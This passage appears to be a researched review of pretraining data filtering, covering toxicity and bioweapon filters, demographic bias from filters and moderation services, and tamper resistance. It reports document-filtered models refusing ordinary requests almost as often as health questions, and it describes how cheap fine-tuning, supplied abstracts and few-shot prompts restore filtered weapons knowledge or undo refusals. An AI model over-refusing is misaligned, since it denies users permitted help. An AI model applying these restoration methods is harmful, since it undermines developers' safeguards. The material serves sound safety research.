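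Token filtering also removed far more of the target, and its advantage grew with the size of the model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with document filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. With token removal, the equivalent was less than one part in 7,000. (The smallest model in the comparison probably used about a thousandth of the largest one's computation, so the figure of 7,000 seems to rest on extending the trend beyond the models they trained.)

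Those two numbers measure how much medical knowledge the models lost, not how much biology they kept. On multiple-choice tests, the largest models did about equally well on the wanted subjects with either kind of filter. Token filtering slightly reduced their biology knowledge and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. So at that size, token filtering removes much more of the target knowledge for about the same loss of related knowledge. It also doesn't need word-by-word labels, since classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents made only slightly worse token filters.

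Document filtering had another drawback when Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did and hardly ever refused ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, though it did better when it only had to produce a special refusal marker instead of a sentence. This still suggests that crude filtering before training can lead to unnecessary refusals after release, a problem few developers would think to look for.

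### Toxic text

Developers were filtering insults, threats and obscenity out of training data before anyone tried to filter out knowledge of weapons. Longpre and colleagues also studied this earlier kind of filtering, in models that are small and old by today's standards. They scored C4, a large collection of web pages, with Perspective, a classifier trained on comments from online forums, and trained a model on what remained at each of five thresholds. Then they fine-tuned every model on each test task.

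| Threshold | Text kept | Change in average question-answering score | Change on biomedical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% | −0.5% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% | −3.0% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% | −2.9% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% | −3.3% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% | −2.5% |

Stricter filtering made the models produce less toxic text, but it also made them worse at recognising toxic text and at answering questions unrelated to toxicity. Fine-tuning didn't fully reverse these losses.

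The drop in general ability could come partly from having less data, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. But when they filtered out low-quality text instead, the average score was 0.7% higher than with no filter, even though 54% of the collection was gone. Which text a filter removes evidently matters a great deal. Pages with high toxicity scores tended to be longer and better written than pages with low ones. In the Pile, books had both the most toxic content and some of the highest quality scores, presumably because many good novels contain swearing and sex. When the researchers deleted the 8% of pages with the *lowest* toxicity scores, the average score rose by 1.7%. According to earlier studies they cite, toxicity filters may also make models worse at handling text from under-represented communities.

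Rathi and Radford cite *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) as further evidence that models with less exposure to toxic text are worse at identifying it and can be harder to train to respond to it properly.

The medical models, by contrast, easily learned to refuse health questions after token filtering. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that these models only had to notice that a question was full of unfamiliar words. Insults are made of familiar words, so recognising them takes experience of how people use those words to hurt each other. In support of this explanation, they found that the filtered models were bad at telling neurology from infectious disease, both of which were unfamiliar because the filter had removed them.

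If this is right, the threshold should depend on the type of harm as well as its severity. A model can decline to discuss nerve agents without knowing how to make one, but it probably can't moderate a forum or serve as a live filter for abuse if its developer has carefully removed abusive text from its training data. Longpre and colleagues recommend leaving toxic text in the pretraining data and later discouraging the model from producing it.

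### How much biology would have to go?

Filtering out weapons knowledge poses a different problem, because it can remove a lot of legitimate science too. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, argued on X in 2026 that it would remove too much. Wei granted that filtering is attractive because jailbreaks and stolen parameters matter less if the model doesn't know how to make a weapon. But when Anthropic looked into filtering for chemical and biological weapons, removing only the most specific information had relatively little effect on what models could do, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could improve those results, but that a filter strong enough to be worth having would probably remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry. That would make the model much less useful to scientists, and Anthropic wasn't sure the reduction in risk would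 be worth it.

Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models got better at doing their own research, since a model that can search the web can look up what it never learned. Anthropic tried filtering that material too, but this didn't give it enough assurance. The company preferred live classifiers, which it can update when somebody finds a new attack. Wei thought filtering could still be useful against other threats, such as by keeping papers about methods for controlling AI systems out of the training data, which would remove little legitimate knowledge.

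Kyle O'Brien, first author on *Deep Ignorance*, replied that the public had too little evidence to judge any of this. Anthropic hadn't said how elaborate its filter was, how much dangerous ability it removed relative to the useful biology lost, or whether the tests used textbook questions or realistic tasks. O'Brien also asked whether the company had run the full experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

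O'Brien also asked what Anthropic had replaced the deleted text with. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. The resulting models, with about 7 billion parameters, scored close to chance on the weapons questions and did about as well as before on ordinary biology. O'Brien accepted that simple filters would struggle to be precise and that multiple-choice tests have limits.

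The published results fit both positions. The filter that Chen and colleagues highlight removed only a third of a medium-sized model's lead over guessing, much as Wei describes for narrow filtering. *Deep Ignorance* used a broader filter, which removed nearly all of its models' lead and did little visible harm to their knowledge of biology, but it measured this with exam questions and on models far smaller than the ones Anthropic sells. Wei was also asking for more than a low test score. Anthropic wanted a model that couldn't help with a weapon even when it could look things up.

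Adding more general biology text will keep a model good at the material in a university course, but it can't restore a finding that appeared only in the deleted virology papers. Wei's worry about scientists is mostly about losing this specialist knowledge, and neither side has published a measurement of how much of it a filter removes. O'Brien is probably right that the evidence is too thin to rule out filtering, but Wei's expectation that a strong filter would hurt specialists seems more likely to be right than wrong.

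O'Brien proposed giving specialists a different model. A developer would pretrain one model on filtered data and then make two versions of it. Almost everybody would use the filtered version, which might be good enough up to the first year of a doctorate. Registered biologists would use a version trained further on the deleted text. Because the two versions share the expensive part of the training, the plan avoids the cost of training separately filtered models, which Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes as prohibitive for the largest ones. Rathi and Radford also expect that putting the deleted material back would be reasonably cheap for a developer. They reason that filtering has most of its effect early in training, since starting it 40% of the way through made it about ten times less effective. This evidence is indirect, because they didn't build the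 two versions to check.

A second model helps only if the developer can tell which text belongs in its training data. In cybersecurity, knowing how an attack works helps people both break into systems and repair them, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as unsettled whether filtering can limit the first use without the second. Anthropic suggests that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

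## Which groups the errors fall on

A weapons filter removes more harmless virology than harmless history. Similarly, a filter for sexual or abusive material can remove more text and images of some groups of people than of others.

A filter can remove a larger share of one group's material because the classifier is biased and gives higher scores to that group's harmless language or pictures. For example, a classifier trained mostly on newspaper English might score a friendly message in another dialect as abuse. It can also happen because a group appears more often in or near harmful material. If 10% of the pictures of women in a collection are pornographic, and 2% of the pictures of men are, even a perfect filter would delete five times as large a share of the pictures of women. A real filter also deletes harmless pictures that look a little like pornography, such as beach photos, and these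 probably show women more often.

Better training examples can correct a biased classifier, but even an accurate one will remove more pictures of women when women appear more often in the harmful material. To compensate, the developer has to find more harmless pictures of women or give more weight to those the filter keeps.

A classifier can also become biased when its examples of abuse mention some groups more than others. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) point out in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that online abuse often targets minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" appear often in the abusive comments that developers use to train classifiers. The classifier then treats the words themselves as signs of abuse. Labelers add to the bias because many don't know African American English and mistake it for abuse.

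### Filtering images

OpenAI ran into this problem in 2022 with DALL-E 2, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Before training it on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, OpenAI wanted to remove graphic violence and sexual content. It started with classifiers trained on a few hundred examples per category. To reduce false positives, OpenAI had people label images that the classifier flagged at a very low threshold, most of which were harmless. To reduce misses, it trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data, found the harmful images that they tended to miss, and searched the collection for similar ones to label.

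OpenAI set its image filter's threshold to catch nearly everything harmful, accepting many false positives. It reasoned that teaching a model something new later is much easier than making it forget. The filter deleted about 5% of the images, which must have been at least ten million, and most of the deleted images didn't break OpenAI's content rules.

This reasoning treats a false positive only as missing knowledge that the developer can add back. But false positives also affect the balance of the remaining images. To check the filter, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, one on the original images and one on the filtered set. The copy trained on the filtered set produced less explicit imagery, as intended, but for the prompt "a ceo" it produced almost only men. The other copy also produced more men than women, but by a smaller margin.

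OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent, so the ratio of "woman" to "man" had fallen by about 9%. That seems small compared with the change in the pictures of chief executives. The imbalance may have been larger among images relevant to that prompt, since the counts cover every kind of image, or the model may have exaggerated it. OpenAI suspected that the collection showed women in more sexualised contexts and that its classifiers might be biased.

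OpenAI's remedy was to give more weight in training to the kinds of images the filter had removed most. Its example is a collection of pictures, half of cats and half of dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Doubling the training loss on every dog picture has the same effect as including each one twice, which restores the balance.

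With real images, OpenAI didn't have to list the categories by hand. It trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the original and filtered collections to predict which collection each image came from. Each surviving image then got this weight:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so an image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In the example, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered collection and 1/3 of the filtered one. The probability that a dog picture came from the unfiltered collection is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, so its weight is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The same calculation gives cat pictures a weight of 0.75, so each dog picture counts twice as much as each cat picture.

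OpenAI kept this classifier weak because one that had learned exactly which images the filter removes would have given every remaining image the same weight and corrected nothing.

After reweighting, one of the two words was 1% less frequent than in the original captions and the other 1% more frequent, though OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear which was which. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights, the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where the company had noticed bias. But the method aims only to restore the balance of the original collection, in which most chief executives were probably men already. It also can't recover the variety of the deleted pictures, because it only gives more weight to those that remain.

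For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad training-data filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the most serious content, such as graphic sexual and hateful images. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this left more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating images of women. An early version sometimes produced suggestive images from innocent requests, most noticeably of women, and the looser filters may have contributed. OpenAI added a classifier that checks finished images, so a live filter did some of the filtering previously done on the training data.

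Even filters that aren't designed to detect harm can have this effect. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited a quality filter on DataComp, a public collection of captioned images. The filter uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image, and keeps the best-matching 30%. The researchers ran face-analysis software on a sample and found 11,000 images with a single face. These included 42.1% more images of men than of women before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. The filter had kept about 29% of the images of men and 25% of those of women. Because it kept so few images overall, this gap of four percentage points had a large effect on the balance.

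The filter was also more likely to remove images whose captions mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people or were in non-Western languages. Hong and colleagues call the pattern "exclusion amplification", because groups that were already scarce in the data often lost the most. They acknowledge that software that infers gender from faces makes many mistakes, but a second method of labelling the faces gave a similar result.

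### Dialects and identity words in training text

The developers of C4, the web collection that Longpre and colleagues used in their toxicity experiments, had already filtered it by deleting every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the list and used a statistical model to estimate the dialect of each page. The filter had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Only 0.07% of the pages left in C4 were in African American English.

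In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only 31% belonged to clusters of largely sexual pages. Other clusters covered subjects such as medicine, science and law. Words for sexual orientations were especially likely to get a page deleted. Dodge and colleagues read a small sample of deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36% of them harmless, respectively. That is a lot of wrongly deleted pages, but most of the sample was sexual or offensive. Even an accurate filter would have removed many of those pages, leaving less text about these groups than about others.

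The dialect figures are less reliable than they look. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used the same dialect model and had three native speakers of African American English check its results. The speakers found features of the dialect in only 23% of the C4 pages that the model rated at least 90% likely to be in it. Many of the pages that the model got wrong were lists of search terms or musicians' names. So some of the deleted pages that Dodge and colleagues counted were probably about hip-hop rather than in African American English. But Deas and colleagues also used a separate tool to detect 17 grammatical features of the dialect, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home", and found that the word list had made every one of them rarer.

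In a test of 16 newer automated filters for language, toxicity or quality, 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English of white Americans. Loosening the filters would keep more text in the dialect, but that text might not represent its speakers fairly. Readers who reviewed texts with features of the dialect in the C4 dataset thought that about half were probably not written by native speakers. Some of these were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect.

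Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, looked at who the text is about instead of who wrote it. They took samples of English web pages, found about 128,000 mentions of named people in each, and matched the names to a database of gender and origin. They then ran five harm filters on the sentences and counted the mentions that each removed, shown here per 10,000 mentions of each group:

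| Filter | Western women | Western men | Postcolonial women | Postcolonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 420 | 230 | 300 | 160 |
| Hatebase word list | 50 | 40 | 90 | 60 |
| Perspective | 13 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| FastText classifier | 90 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| profanity-check | 89 | 21 | 52 | 22 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically remove mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The differences for Perspective are too small to mean much, but two of the other classifiers removed mentions of Western women three or four times as often as mentions of Western men. Much of this gap may come from correct filtering. The most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common before filtering.

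Switching filters also changes which text a developer removes. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged.

### Effects on the trained model

Missing text harms a group only if the model gets worse at something as a result. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues tested this in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) with 1.4-billion-parameter models. They filtered C4 with Perspective at thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents.

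Without the filter, the model predicted sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. The filter made predictions worse for both, but more so for actresses. The unfiltered model predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about European Americans, yet filtering worsened predictions most for text about Hispanic Americans. The filter created new gaps between groups and also widened an old one, since even without the filter the model was much worse at predicting tweets in African American English than tweets in White-aligned English.

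Xu and colleagues found larger effects when they tried to make GPT-2 (2019) less toxic after training. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. One method, which used a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it wrote, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. Under a second method, whose strength could be varied, it was nearly 400 times as high at the strongest setting. These models are very old now, and nobody would release one with a gap that large. But the bias came from the labelled examples, and a newer model filtered with the same examples could inherit it.

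Welbl and colleagues also tried a live filter. The model wrote up to four continuations of a text, and the filter returned the first one with a very low toxicity score, or the lowest-scoring one if none passed. A version of this filter looked much fairer than the training-data filters on the same measure, because the loss rose by only 0.09 to 0.13 for every group.

The comparison is misleading, though, as Welbl and colleagues proved. If a live filter lets any given text through at least 1% of the time, the system remains at least 1% as likely to produce that text as it was without the filter. This adds at most ln(100), or about 4.6, to the total loss on the text, which is only 0.046 per token over 100 tokens. A filter could therefore reject nearly everything about actresses and still look fair, so researchers have to count a live filter's decisions to find bias.

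Training-data filters and live filters can also make each other's bias worse. After strict filtering of its training data, the model produced so little toxic text that human raters judged most of its outputs with high toxicity scores to be false positives. With the strictest filtering, 30.2% of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Because of the base-rate problem, a live filter on such a model would raise mostly false alarms, many of them about whichever groups the classifier misjudges.

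Bias can also enter between the two filters. Developers often train a model further using a reward model, which scores its answers according to human preferences. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched those preferences about 4% less accurately for African American English than for White-aligned English.

### Live filters today

Current live filters still treat dialects differently. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used a language model to rewrite each of 4,616 image-generator prompts, about half of them harmful, in five dialects of English. They tested several filters, including NSFW-T, an open-source classifier, and OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that scores text for other developers.

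| Version of the prompts | Harmless prompts flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful prompts caught by OpenAI's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American English | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean English | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 25.4% |

One harmless prompt described a black-and-white photo of an unmade bed with a laptop on it. NSFW-T scored the standard version 0.07 and the African American English version 0.69, above its threshold of 0.5. To test whether the filter was just reacting to unusual spelling, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by CLIP. The typos barely changed the false-positive rate.

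OpenAI's filter flagged no more than about 0.25% of the harmless prompts in any dialect, so its false positive rate could differ only slightly between dialects. But it caught only 24.1% of the harmful prompts in Bavarian, compared with 31.9% in standard German. A developer who checks only for wrongful blocks would not find this bias.

Both kinds of error can harm the same group. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) describes an audit that sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on words such as "black" to detect hate speech. They wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that argued against hate, and harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people. They also missed hate speech that didn't name its targets, especially when it was aimed at LGBTQ people. Moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other,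 so reducing both takes a better classifier.

### Users who never complain

Bias caused by deleting training data can affect everyone who uses the model. Anyone who asked OpenAI's filtered model for a picture of a chief executive would almost certainly have got a man, with no sign that a filter had been used. OpenAI's count of caption words took a few minutes, but it required both the filtered and unfiltered data, and outsiders rarely have either. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers didn't release their filter code, and that recent reports tended to describe the filtering only in general terms.

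A live filter is much easier to examine than a filter on training data, because blocked users can complain and researchers can test it from outside. Kim and colleagues did this by sending the same request in different dialects.

Complaints are a poor guide to who is being blocked. Xu and colleagues warn that speakers of African American English may stop using a system, or switch to the English of white Americans to get it to work, though they didn't measure how many people do this. Someone who rewrites a blocked request and gets an answer may look like a satisfied customer in the company's records, and the company has no further data on someone who leaves.

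Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 100 requests from speakers of standard English and 300 from an equal number of dialect speakers. If 10% of the first group's blocks lead to a complaint and only 2% of the second group's do, the company receives 10 complaints from standard speakers and 6 from dialect speakers. The company would conclude that the filter wrongly blocks standard speakers more often, when it wrongly blocks dialect speakers three times as often. Retuning the filter to reduce complaints could widen the gap.

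If the people affected never complain, bias in a live filter can stay hidden as long as bias from deleted data. It is still easier to fix, and a developer can look for it without waiting for complaints by testing paired prompts. This also avoids having to work out which users belong to which group, which the dialect model that Deas and colleagues checked would do poorly. But the developer must think of the right dialects and get realistic examples of them. Kim and colleagues used machine-written dialect that no native speaker had checked.

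Once a developer has found the bias, fixing it may not take much data. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on standard English alone, and its false-positive rates on the dialects differed from its rate on standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When dialect prompts made up 1% of the training examples, the gap fell below 0.2 points. The test prompts came from the same machine-written set as the training prompts, so fixing the bias for real speech would probably take more data.

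## Does filtering training data make a model harder to jailbreak or retrain?

People can try to get around a model's refusals with a jailbreak, an input written for that purpose. If they have the model's parameters, they can also fine-tune it until it stops refusing or learns what the filter kept out. A model's tamper resistance is the amount of further training needed to restore that knowledge. Filtering should help against both methods, since no prompt can extract a fact the model never learned. Experiments with technical knowledge mostly support this, but in experiments with toxic and generally harmful text, filtered models were sometimes easier to misuse.

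### A deliberately broad filter

Much of the evidence on technical knowledge comes from *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues built its keyword list by having Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, pick technical terms out of about 15,000 papers related to biological weapons. They kept a term if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers were in those 15,000. The list is very broad, and a random sample of it includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "memory b cells".

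The team preferred deleting too much to missing anything. Their strict filter deleted every document that the list flagged, which removed 8.42% of the documents for the main part of pretraining. The lenient filter did the same until the last phase, when it used the small language model, ModernBERT, to recheck flagged documents. This cut the share deleted in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%.

The 44% precision at 98% recall in the earlier worked example is for the list without ModernBERT, and it is a poor guide to the list's precision on real web pages. The team's test set consisted mostly of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. It also included about 7,700 web pages, but the team drew these from pages the list had already flagged, so every harmless page among them counted as a false positive.

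The training data for ModernBERT gives a better idea of the list's precision on the web. Llama labelled about 75,000 of the flagged web pages and judged that only 11% contained the target knowledge. If those pages were typical, the strict filter deleted about 31 million harmless documents to remove 4 million harmful ones. At a threshold of 0.5, ModernBERT removed only one in nine of the flagged pretraining documents, which fits this estimate, though ModernBERT had learned partly from Llama's labels.

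The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included more science and exam-style questions. They tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP, many of which were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and three other models all picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question. The team dropped those 405. They also tried a second format, in which they showed the model each answer separately and compared the probability the model assigned to each. Random guessing scores about 25% in either format.

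| Filter | Multiple choice | Each answer scored alone | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict (list only) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Lenient (ModernBERT in the last phase) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models fell to about the level of guessing only in the second format. On multiple choice, they kept between half and three fifths of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may come from test-taking skill, since removing the questions that are easiest to guess doesn't remove every clue.

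A fourth model used ModernBERT in both phases and scored 35.3% and 25.7%, almost the same as the model with the strict filter. The documents ModernBERT put back therefore can't have contained much of the target knowledge.

### Retraining on the missing subject

To test tamper resistance, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 24,453 papers about the filtered subjects, going through them twice for a total of 305 million tokens and 10,000 training steps. Earlier protections, added to finished models, usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models held up better than models with such protections in all but one comparison, and the team puts the improvement at more than a factor of ten.

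Circuit breaking, one of the other protections tested, trains a finished model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal activity. It failed quickly even under fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which left the filtered models' scores on the weapons questions unchanged. This resilience is an advantage for open-weight models, because many people fine-tune them for innocent reasons and could remove a fragile protection by accident.

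Fine-tuning for ten thousand steps is still cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of these runs would cost about $50 in rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more for very little money. They expect finding good training text to be the main obstacle, and point out that WMDP's papers and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. Some of that must have paid for writing the questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. But the papers in WMDP are fairly harmless, and text that would teach someone to build a weapon may be much harder to collect. How much the quality of this text matters is an open question.

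Maiwald and colleagues themselves studied protein language models, for which the data to filter is easy to find. These models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and can predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Their developers already use filtering. The training data for Evo 2, an open-weight model, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins, which come from a public database. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and barely changed their performance on others. The effect was largest in the biggest models. It was uneven across viruses, with retroviruses accounting for about 78% of the lost ability to predict viral sequences.

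Fine-tuning on the deleted proteins brought the models back to the level of the unfiltered ones. The most expensive case, a model with 3 billion parameters, took about a billion tokens and cost $47 to $79 in computing. Restoring a model with 650 million parameters took at least nine times as much computation as restoring one with 150 million. If the computation needed keeps rising this steeply with size, a very large filtered model could be expensive to restore, but no one has tested filtered models near that size.

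### Why 100,000 tokens were enough in one experiment

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, restored filtered models with far less training than O'Brien and colleagues used. They trained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages after filtering out medicine. Their filter removed the highest-scoring 20% of the text, including 99% of the medical documents, but only 45% of the documents it removed were medical. They then fine-tuned each model on biomedical papers from PubMed until it predicted unseen PubMed papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The largest model needed 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, while O'Brien and colleagues used 3,000 times as much text.

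The two results are compatible, mainly because the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next token of a paper, and many of those tokens depend on the layout and stock phrases of scientific writing. An unfiltered model trained on web pages has seen little of that style, and a filtered model can learn it quickly from a few papers. This probably lets the filtered model match the unfiltered one before it has relearned much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about particular findings, which a model can't answer from knowing the style alone.

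Another of Glarou and Jaggi's results supports this explanation. Token filtering leaves a model knowing much less medicine than document filtering does, but their largest token-filtered model matched the unfiltered model on PubMed after only 0.23 million tokens. It could hardly have relearned the missing medicine from that little text.

The unfiltered models also differed in how hard they were to match. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model was trained on about 21 billion tokens, so it can't have learned much medicine and was relatively easy to match. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on 27 times as much text.

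Part of the gap may come from how hard the researchers tried. For each model, Glarou and Jaggi searched for the fine-tuning settings that reached the target with the fewest tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report a single learning rate (how far each step changes the parameters) for all their runs, and they accept that other attacks could probably get more out of their models. Their figure of 300 million tokens is best read as the amount they tried, since a more determined attacker might need far fewer.

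### Training against the deleted text

Glarou and Jaggi's main aim was to make filtered models harder to restore. Normally, a developer throws away the text that the filter deletes. They kept the most clearly medical part of it and used it for suppression, which means training the model to predict that text badly:

1. The model trains for 50 steps on the filtered data as usual.
2. It then takes one step on the deleted medical text, and the training software changes the parameters in the direction that makes the right tokens *less* likely.
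3. The cycle repeats until pretraining ends.

This adds about 2% to the computation. The table shows how many million tokens of PubMed papers it took for each model to reach the unfiltered model's level. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, to the filtered models after pretraining.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
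|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression multiplied the required fine-tuning by 20. It did little damage to general knowledge but made the model somewhat worse at biology questions than filtering alone did. The protection is still weak in absolute terms, because the 2.09 million tokens amount to 0.01% of the model's pretraining text.

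A classifier's false positives do more harm under suppression than under ordinary filtering. When an ordinary filter wrongly flags a harmless document, the model misses the chance to learn from it. Under suppression, the model may also be trained to get that document wrong, which can damage its grasp of related subjects. Glarou and Jaggi therefore used a lower threshold to select text for deletion and a higher one to select text for suppression. They suppressed only the top-scoring 5% of text, with a precision of 94% and a recall of 51%. Under the cost rule, the threshold should rise in this way when false positives do more harm.

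A harmful document that the classifier misses also does more harm than it seems to, because the model learns from it as usual and suppression doesn't directly counteract what it taught. Suppression helps only if its effects spread from the documents it does cover. Some spread is likely, since the suppressed models also did worse on medical exam questions. Glarou and Jaggi didn't vary the quality of their classifier, so we don't know how much extra damage either kind of classifier error does.

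The damage to neighbouring subjects can become severe. Training software keeps running averages of recent gradients to smooth its steps. In the main experiments, ordinary training and suppression used separate averages. When Glarou and Jaggi made them share one set in a small model, the model's loss on biology text rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57. The extra damage to medical predictions mostly disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

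Suppressing only the medical words in each document, rather than the whole document, preserved more of the model's biology knowledge but made its medical knowledge easier to restore. At 113 million parameters, a model with word-level suppression needed 2.4 times as much fine-tuning to restore that knowledge as a model with filtering alone, and a model with whole-document suppression needed 3.1 times as much.

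### Prompts that supply the answer

Most people who misuse a model never change its parameters. O'Brien and colleagues tried two attacks that rely on prompts alone. One put 16 example questions with correct answers before the real question. The other used software to search for a string of text that made the model more likely to answer correctly. Filtered models revealed less than the unfiltered model under both attacks. Filtering did better on average than circuit breaking against the automated search but worse against the example questions. Models with both protections did best overall.

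These models had not been trained to refuse requests, so the tests measured whether a model could answer a dangerous question but not whether a filtered chatbot would try to.

Filtering fails when the prompt contains the missing information. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers on the filtered subjects. Filtered models did poorly when they saw only the question but, like the unfiltered model, did well when they also saw the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this improvement, because it interferes with the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. But every protection failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together, when the team both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

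O'Brien and colleagues argue that this weakness is less serious than it looks, because anybody who can find the right passage can read it without a model's help. Their argument is reasonable for a model that only repeats an abstract, but less reassuring for one that can search hundreds of papers, explain them to a novice and work out how they fit together. Wei's doubts about filtering, described earlier, concern this second kind of model. On a closed model, a live filter can at least check what the model does with the material it finds.

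A company could also make use of this weakness by keeping dual-use papers in a separate database and letting its model search them only for trusted users. Everyone else would get the filtered model without the database.

### When filtering weakened refusals

In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering either made the model safer or made no difference. Two studies of filtering toxic or generally harmful text found cases where it made the model less safe.

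Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web documents for harm from 0 to 5. They used two classifiers and took the higher score, so that few harmful documents would get through. They trained one model with 1.7 billion parameters on all the data and another only on documents that scored 0. After pretraining, both models got the same chat training, including examples of refusing harmful requests. They then fine-tuned both models on school mathematics problems, to imitate a customer adapting the model for a harmless purpose.

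After further training on mathematics, the model originally trained on everything complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the one originally trained only on the safest documents complied with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn how to respond to unsafe text if it has never seen any.

The test is better evidence of how long refusals last than of how well they withstand clever prompts. Right after chat training, the model trained on everything complied with only 1.6% of harmful requests, so the mathematics training had undone nearly all of its refusal training. The filtered model's refusals wore off a little more. A difference of five percentage points is also a modest basis for a general rule.

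What happened next is more informative. Maini and colleagues kept the strict filter and added new text in stages:

| Training data | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| All documents | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus mildly harmful documents, rewritten to explain the harm | 33.6% |
| Plus conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests | 25.1% |
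| Plus educational articles on why such requests are wrong | 23.0% |

The filtered model did better than the unfiltered one after it was trained on new text that discussed harmful material without reproducing it in its original form. So even if models need some exposure to bad behaviour to refuse well, the raw documents may not be the best source.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to training data instead of removing it. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on C4, the filtered web collection described earlier, mixed with posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 the same and varied the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25%. They trained every version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

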